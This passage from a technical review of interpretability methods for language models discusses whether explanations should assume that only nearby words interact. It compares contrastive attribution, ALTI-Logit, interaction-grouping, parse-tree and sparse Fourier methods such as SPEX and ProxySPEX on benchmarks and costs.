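To test this more widely, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. They used simple rules to identify the earlier word that determines which version is correct, then measured that word's mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by its rank in the explanation. A score of 1 means the word always ranked first, and a score of 0.5 could mean it always ranked second.

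The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Gradient × input multiplies each word's gradient by its internal representation, and erasure leaves out one word at a time. Each pair of numbers is the ordinary score followed by the contrastive score.

| What must agree | Average distance, in tokens | Random scores | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 → 0.603 | 0.604 → 0.363 |
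| Determiner and noun, with an adjective | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 → 0.482 | 0.583 → 0.680 |
| Pronoun and antecedent, in gender | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 → 0.791 | 0.764 → 0.964 |
| Subject and verb, with a distractor | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 → 0.631 | 0.434 → 0.502 |

Ordinary gradient × input almost always identifies the deciding word when it is adjacent, probably because the method tends to give the previous word a high score. It does worse than random scores when the deciding word is further back, and using contrast improves it. Yin and Neubig found that the benefit of contrast mostly grew with distance across the constructions.

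The pattern did not hold for pronoun gender on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, where contrast made both methods slightly worse. The distances also averaged less than four tokens even in the longest case, so the experiment provides little evidence about words ten or fifty positions back. It does show that the choice of value function can make a model's explanations look more or less local.

Transformers mix information between positions, which can have a similar effect. A method that credits everything at a position to the word originally there can credit a nearby word for something that came from a distant one.

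In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) trace this mixing back to the input with a method called ALTI-Logit. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the score of the next word. An earlier word makes up half of the representation at the first position and a quarter of the representation at the second, so its contribution is 10/2 + 4/4 = 6.

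ALTI-Logit was compared with a simpler version that skips the tracing, and with gradient and erasure methods. The tests used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, including GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Tracing helped most when the word that determined the prediction was far from it. On the subject-verb tests, including the data set from Linzen and colleagues, ALTI-Logit's attributions agreed best with the grammar for every model. In one sentence where GPT-2 gave "has" a higher probability than "have", ALTI-Logit identified the subject, "report". Erasure and two gradient methods missed that word and disagreed with one another.

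An attribution can match the grammar without being faithful, since the model could reach the right verb in some other way. The tested models are also far smaller than current ones. Still, part of the apparent locality in attributions may come from the methods.

### Pronouns and the names they refer to

Coreference, where two expressions refer to the same person or thing, often crosses sentence boundaries, unlike agreement. One of Ding and Koehn's examples comes from CoNLL-2012, a standard collection of documents with coreference marked. It is a report about the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. The last complete sentence is "Eve Conette reports from Jerusalem", and the next begins "Defending what", after which the model should expect "he".

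The nearest mention of Barak by name is 24 words before the pronoun, two sentences back, and his full name is about 60 words back. None of the five words just before the pronoun refers to a person. Widening the window to seven words would make the explanation worse, because the only person mentioned in the window would be Eve Conette.

Ding and Koehn found 586 cases in 2,280 documents, about one for every four documents, where a gendered pronoun followed mentions of people of both genders and the nearest person mentioned had the wrong gender. They left out "it" and "they", so the count covers only one kind of difficult case, not distant coreference in general.

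They used these cases and three other sets of sentences to test saliency methods, which score words using gradients. They replaced each model's last layer with one that predicted only whether the coming verb was singular or plural, or the gender of the coming pronoun. When the model predicted correctly, an explanation passed if its highest-scoring noun with the right number or gender outscored every noun with the wrong one.

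The table gives the percentage of these explanations that passed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. A QRNN is a faster relative of the LSTM. The "nearest noun" column gives the result of always choosing the closest candidate, the crudest form of the locality assumption.

| Test sentences | Nearest noun | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
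| Verb number, newspaper text | 50.2 | 80.5 | 59.9 | 85.1 |
| Verb number, constructed sentences | 14.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 87.9 |
| Pronoun gender, CoNLL documents | 0 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 95.1 |
| Pronoun gender, constructed sentences | 50.0 | 98.1 | 80.1 | 100 |

The zero is by design, because Ding and Koehn kept only documents where the nearest person had the wrong gender. The newspaper result is also worse than it would be on ordinary text, because they removed verbs that directly follow their subjects. Comparing the models is more useful. They predicted gender about equally well on the CoNLL documents (71 to 76 per cent correct), but the explanations for the two recurrent networks were much less reliable.

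Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through the many steps of a recurrent network. If so, a gradient-based measurement on an LSTM could show influence falling with distance even where the model uses the distant word. The plain gradient without averaging passed only 26.6 per cent of the time for the LSTM on these documents.

The test is also lenient, because any noun with the right number or gender counts as correct. In one sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", every method gave the most credit to a singular noun that was not the subject, apparently the nearer "recovery". The model's prediction was correct, and it is hard to tell whether the explanations were wrong or the model had used the nearer noun.

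Jumelet and colleagues studied pronouns that refer to someone in the same sentence, as in "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him." They used 500 sentences for each combination of genders and recorded whether the LSTM preferred "he" or "she" after "because". When the subject was a man and the nearer object was a woman, it preferred "he" in 58.6 per cent of cases. With the genders reversed, it preferred "he" in 37.0 per cent. The model therefore preferred the pronoun matching the more distant person slightly more often.

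The model defaulted to masculine pronouns, much as it had defaulted to singular verbs. When Jumelet and colleagues replaced the people with stereotypically female occupations, the model still preferred "he" in 84.6 per cent of cases. So even when a human reader can easily tell who a pronoun refers to, the model's choice of pronoun may depend little on any word in the text.

Syntactic neighbourhoods worked well for the distant negation but are much less useful for pronouns. In the sentence about the monk, the path from "she" runs through "nice" to "liked", and then to either "monk" or "nun". Both are three links away, so distance in the tree doesn't favour either one. The tree may also be only a partial guide to what a model does. Jumelet and Zuidema found that, in RoBERTa, how well the model's interactions matched the tree had a correlation of only 0.14 with its judgement of whether the sentence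 was acceptable.

There is no path for Barak, because a dependency tree covers a single sentence. One could link the trees of successive sentences at their roots, but the distance between a name and a pronoun would then depend mostly on how many sentences separate them.

Using whole sentences as units helps. A neighbourhood of two sentences on each side, as in MExGen, would include the nearest mention of Barak, but not the sentence four back that gives his full name and office. However, the score would belong to the whole sentence, and splitting that sentence into words to find the name would lose the link again. A link can also be lost when the related words are in two separate texts, such as a question and the passage that answers it.

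## Explanation methods that let distant words interact

Several explanation methods can find links between distant words because they ignore position when they look for interactions. One group of researchers ran their method with and without the rule that only neighbouring words can interact, which is the most direct test of the contiguity claim so far. Other methods replace this rule with a different assumption, such as that words combine according to grammar or that only a few interactions matter. None of these papers reports how interaction strength varies with distance, but their results suggest that explanations leave something out when they follow the rule.

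### Grouping words with and without the contiguity rule

Ju and colleagues start with each word as its own group and repeatedly merge the two groups that interact most strongly, wherever they are in the text. After n − 1 merges, a single group holds all n words. To measure the interaction between groups A and B, they take any existing attribution method and check how much masking one group changes the other's score:

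interaction = | a(A) − a(A, with B masked) | + | a(B) − a(B, with A masked) |

Here a is the attribution score. In the invented "not good" example, leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −1.2 next to "not" and +2.0 with "not" masked, a change of 3.2. The score of "not" also changes by 3.2, from −3.5 to −0.3, when "good" is masked, so the interaction is 6.4. Under leave-one-out, each half of the formula is the size of the four-run difference from the first section, measured with the rest of the text in place.

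In the example with "has a" and "available", the method first joins "Buffet" in one sentence with "buffet" in the other, and soon after joins "has a" with "available". It also links distant words within a single sentence. In "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", it groups "courage" with "is inspiring", which begins seven words later.

Ju and colleagues tested the method on BERT with film-review sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Ju, Zhang and colleagues later published revised results in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (2023). The table gives AOPC averaged over both data sets, both ways of removing words (padding and deletion) and two removal levels (10 and 20 per cent).

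| Method | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| L-Shapley | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| New method | 62.8 | 63.6 with leave-one-out, 68.5 with LIME |

The new method beats HEDGE by about 8 points in the 2022 version, but the two methods differ in how they divide the text, score spans and measure interactions, as well as in the contiguity rule. LIME's average rose by 6.3 points between the two versions, which suggests that a baseline's settings can matter almost as much as the choice of method. In the 2023 version, ordinary LIME, which builds no groups, comes within about a point of the new method with leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

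Their ablation, which changes one part of the method at a time, is much cleaner evidence. They ran the leave-one-out version three ways: as designed, with only adjacent groups allowed to merge, and with groups merged at random. They then replaced the highest-ranked words with padding and measured how fast BERT's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with the original design, which lets distant groups merge, than with the adjacent-only version at every removal level on both data sets. The adjacent-only version still did much better than random merging or leave-one-out without groups, so unbroken spans capture much, but not all, of the benefit of grouping.

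The unrestricted search's better scores suggest that BERT combines some words that are not adjacent, at least on masked text. If all the strong interactions were between adjacent groups, both versions of the search would make the same merges and get the same scores. Some advantage for the unrestricted version is unsurprising, though, because it has more groups to choose from. In a 20-word sentence, its first merge can join any of 190 pairs, compared with 19 adjacent ones. It also chooses groups by masking words, and the test also scores groups by masking words.

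The ablation does not show how far apart those words are. Two words with one word between them break the contiguity rule just as two words in different sentences do, so the result is evidence against the contiguity claim but is little evidence about the neighbours-only claim. Ju and colleagues also argue that the rule does not suit transformers, because attention relates all words in parallel. This argument is weaker because a model that can combine distant words may still mostly combine nearby ones.

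### Parse trees and learned structure

Some methods choose which words to combine according to grammar. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use a constituency tree, which divides a sentence into phrases, those phrases into smaller phrases, and so on down to single words. Both had also worked on L-Shapley. For each phrase S in the tree, LS-Tree runs the model with only that phrase unmasked and records the score v(S), measured relative to the empty text. It then finds the word scores ψ that come closest to adding up correctly for every phrase:

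minimise Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψ(i) ]², with the inner sum over the words i in S

For "not good", the tree has three nodes: "not" (−0.3), "good" (+2.0) and the whole phrase (−1.5). The best fit gives −1.37 to "not" and +0.93 to "good". Each word receives a third of the −3.2 interaction, whereas the Shapley value gives each word half.

LS-Tree measures the interaction at a node by how much the word scores change when that node is added to the fit. It considers only interactions between siblings, the parts that combine directly to form a larger phrase. In the film-review fragment, "not" is a sibling of the phrase "heartwarming or entertaining", so the method can detect that "not" reverses the phrase even though "entertaining" is three positions away.

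Distance within a sentence therefore matters less, but the contiguity rule still applies, because each phrase in an ordinary constituency tree is an unbroken span. For the sentence about the band, LS-Tree could measure how "is inspiring" combines with everything before it, but it could not single out "courage". Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and do not consider interactions between sentences, so the method would miss the link between Barak's name and a later pronoun.

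Their results suggest that some strong interactions involve long phrases. In BERT, the node where "but" joins its two sides had 2.1 times the average interaction score on film-review sentences and 3.4 times the average on IMDB reviews. However, a convolutional network whose filters cover at most five words also scored 3.4 times its own average on IMDB. A high score may therefore partly reflect how a network combines evidence in its last layers, rather than whether it has learned what "but" does.

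Other tree methods still join only adjacent phrases. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) does this on the grounds that interactions between non-adjacent phrases are usually small. It also defines a score for the share of interaction that the tree leaves out, which is a useful check for any method that relies on adjacency.

The Poincaré method, introduced in *PE*, learns its structure from the model's internal representations of words. It maps these into hyperbolic space, which suits tree-like structures because the available room grows very quickly away from the centre. It learns two such maps, one reflecting how closely each word's meaning matches a label and the other reflecting the word's place in the dependency tree. The method joins words according to their effect on the prediction, their distance in the first map and their depth in the second. *PE*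 gives "Even" and "sorrow" in the sentence "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness" as an important pair that methods that group only adjacent words cannot isolate.

The Poincaré method replaces the Shapley value with leave-one-out to save time. The rationale is that a language model can fill in missing words, so there is no need to test smaller coalitions. This reasoning is doubtful when words interact, because leave-one-out can then give each word twice its Shapley value.

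With BERT, the Poincaré method's AOPC after deleting 20 per cent of the words was 0.235 higher than that of Ju and colleagues' leave-one-out version on short film reviews, and 0.067 higher on Yelp reviews. It ran about six times as fast as their LIME version. But when the researchers removed one component at a time, the leave-one-out score mattered more than syntax or semantics, so the results give limited support for using linguistic structure. The direct measurements on GPT-2 and BERT also showed that syntactic distance is a poor guide to interaction.

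### Searching for a few strong interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make no assumption about where interacting words are. They assume sparsity, which means that only a small number of word groups have much effect on the output. SPEX writes the model's score for any masked version of a text as a sum over groups of words:

f(m) = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of words in K left unmasked)

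Here m denotes which words are unmasked, the sum runs over every group K, and F(K) is the group's Fourier coefficient. Masking or unmasking a word in a group switches that group's term between +F(K) and −F(K). If the score is 1 only when "not" and "good" are both present, four terms describe the score completely: 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each word and 1/4 for the pair. The same four terms are enough when the two words are at opposite ends of a 300-word review. They also give each word its exact Shapley value of 1/2, which L-Shapley would miss.

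A 300-word text has 2³⁰⁰ coefficients, so SPEX has to find the large ones without checking them all. It does this in four steps:

1. Set up eight switches, each controlling a random half of the words. Flipping a switch masks its unmasked words and unmasks the others. Run the model on all 256 settings.
2. Transform the 256 outputs into 256 sums of coefficients. If few groups matter, many of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.
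3. Repeat the runs with various extra sets of words flipped. A coefficient changes sign when its group shares an odd number of words with the extra set, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, chooses the extra sets so that SPEX can recover the group even if some signs are wrong.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look for more in what remains.

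SPEX uses three independent sets of switches. For a text of 300 words, it flips 45 extra sets, which with the original makes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 model runs. The settings in the experiments suit groups of up to about five words. No step uses the distance between words.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicted the model's output on new, randomly masked versions of the same text. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. R² is better suited to studying interactions than the deletion test, because an explanation that misses a strong interaction will often predict the wrong output. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which scores words separately, and with Faith-Banzhaf, which here includes every pair of words.

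| Task and model | Inputs per text | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 256–511 words | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
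| HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

In reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding interactions between all pairs of words raises R² from 0.67 to 0.90. The table does not show how much of that gain comes from nearby pairs. Refitting the regression with only the nearby pairs would show this, but none of these papers does so. A 50-word review has 1,225 pairs, of which only 97 are at most two positions apart. If a regression with only those 97 pairs predicted the output nearly as well as one with all 1,225, the locality assumption would be a good approximation for that text.

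Random masking removes about half of the words, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on badly damaged text. An explanation could do this well and still be less accurate on text close to the original, which is usually what a reader wants to understand.

Two of the examples involve distant interactions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one case with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. There are 341,376 possible groups of three, so this is very unlikely to be luck, but Kang and colleagues show only one such case in detail.

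The other example is a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered it incorrectly 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley" interacted with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was following the familiar version of the problem. The first "trolley" is 32 words before "pulling", so neither a neighbourhood of a few words nor an unbroken span could isolate this group.

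### How sparse interactions are

There is fairly good evidence that interactions are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in several large language models, using 20 inputs for each combination of model and data set, and found that a few were strong and the great majority were close to zero. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX's explanations used about 100 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words.

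But the assumption of sparsity can fail in the same way as the assumption of locality, because many weak interactions can add up. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. On film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX has an R² of 0.76, so it leaves 24 per cent of the variation in the model's output unexplained. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic, it leaves more than half unexplained at the same length. The search may have missed some strong groups, or the unexplained part may consist of many small effects. Anyone can measure the unexplained part for a given text with some extra random masks, which is an advantage of this approach. The papers on L-Shapley and HEDGE do not report an equivalent figure.

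### Large groups that come with their subgroups

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs for a single explanation, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer runs because it adds a second assumption, called hierarchy, that if a large group of words matters, so do smaller groups within it.

They tested hierarchy on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. For each of the strongest groups that SPEX found, they left out one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also among the strongest. On average, more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups were.

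Part of this result follows from the Fourier form. If the output is 1 only when three particular words are all present, the eight coefficients for those words and their subgroups all have size 1/8. The hierarchy is then perfect, although no pair of the words has any effect without the third. The test therefore shows that the coefficients have a pattern that makes them easier to find, but not that large interactions grow out of smaller ones in the ordinary sense.

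ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the language model on the results, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A tree might branch first on whether "not" is present and then on whether "good" is, so it can represent their interaction however far apart the two words are. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set on the film-review and captioning tasks.

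Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. Fitting the trees also takes time, so total time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for an image-and-text model. Hierarchy fails for an exclusive-or between two words because neither word has an average effect under random masking, which leaves a tree no basis for splitting on either one first.

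*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) improves on ProxySPEX with a method called ProxySHAP. Both methods fit trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, but ProxySHAP calculates Shapley interactions directly from the trees. This avoids a step that can require exponentially more computation as the trees get deeper. Across 54 data sets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP's estimates had lower error than ProxySPEX's, and it could handle more than 1,000 inputs.

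ProxySHAP can also use the trees' prediction errors to correct its estimates. This correction would make the answer exact if one ran the model on every coalition, but with fewer runs it adds random error, which grows quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, it needs many more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest group. For pairs in a 300-word text, that means far more than 300 runs, and in their experiments on medium-sized problems the correction helped only above 10,000 runs.

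For language models, ProxySHAP's estimates could be compared with exact interactions only for texts of up to 25 inputs. The larger comparisons used tables, graphs and artificial problems for which there are faster ways to compute the exact answer. Its accuracy on long texts is therefore plausible but harder to confirm.

### Costs and failures on a 300-word text

The table compares these methods against a narrow window for a 300-word text. The ProxySPEX figures use 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n runs, the range that Butler and colleagues tested.

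| Method | Model runs | What it assumes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-Shapley, two neighbours on each side | about 4,800 | Distant words do not change a word's contribution | "don't" nine words before "good" |
| LS-Tree | at most about 600 | Words combine as in the parse tree | A name and a pronoun in different sentences |
| Leave-one-out grouping by Ju and colleagues | about 270,000, or half that with stored results | Strong interactions are visible with the rest of the text in place | Two pairs of words that each have the same effect |
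| SPEX | 35,328 | Few groups matter | Thousands of weak interactions |
| ProxySPEX | about 4,900 to 19,700 | Few groups matter, and large ones come with subgroups | An exclusive-or between two words |

L-Shapley needs few runs when its window is narrow, but the number rises quickly as the window widens. It needs about 76,800 runs with four neighbours on each side and 307,200 with five, nearly nine times as many as SPEX. Beyond three neighbours on each side, searching the whole text therefore takes fewer runs, provided that few interactions matter. Unless only a few runs per word are possible, this sparsity assumption is probably the better starting point, because it allows for distant negation and coreference.

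These methods could also provide the missing evidence about how far apart interacting words are. SPEX and ProxySPEX already list the strongest groups in each text, so researchers could count how many positions each group spans without running the model again.

### Why unbroken spans are easier to read

There is a reasonable case for showing people unbroken spans, even if a model often combines distant words. Readers are used to phrases, and a hierarchy of adjacent phrases fits neatly into a tree diagram above the text. Groups with gaps don't fit neatly into such a diagram, so Ju and colleagues show only the newly merged group at each level. They did not test whether people understood these diagrams, because they thought a reliable study would be too large for them to afford.

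Separate scores for each word also have a problem, because readers do not interpret each score on its own. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 people sentences from Wikipedia in which darker shading meant that a word was more important to a model. Participants looked at one word in each of 150 sentences and rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model. The shading represented random scores for 64 participants and SHAP values for the other 36.

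The shading of neighbouring words changed a word's rating, even after the analysis accounted for the word's own shading, length and other features. With random scores, the rating moved towards the importance of the word on the left if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and away from it if they did not. With SHAP values, the word on the right affected ratings within phrases instead. The bias is modest, since a word's own shading had by far the strongest effect. Jacovi and colleagues caution that their results apply only to settings like theirs, with English text and participants recruited online.

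This supports giving "New York" a single score, since readers partly combine the two words anyway. But it concerns how people read an explanation, and a model may combine words differently. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. An explanation that highlights a single phrase could mislead readers in this way if the model's prediction depended on a negation elsewhere in the sentence.

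A possible compromise is to keep each unit unbroken but allow links between distant units. Sun distinguishes explanations that score pairs of single tokens from those that score interactions between spans. A 300-word text has 44,850 pairs of words, too many to read, but a link between "has a buffet" in one sentence and "available" in another is easy to follow. A method could search for interactions at any distance and then display the strongest as a few linked phrases. Jacovi and colleagues tested only word-level shading, so it is still unclear whether people would interpret linked phrases more accurately.
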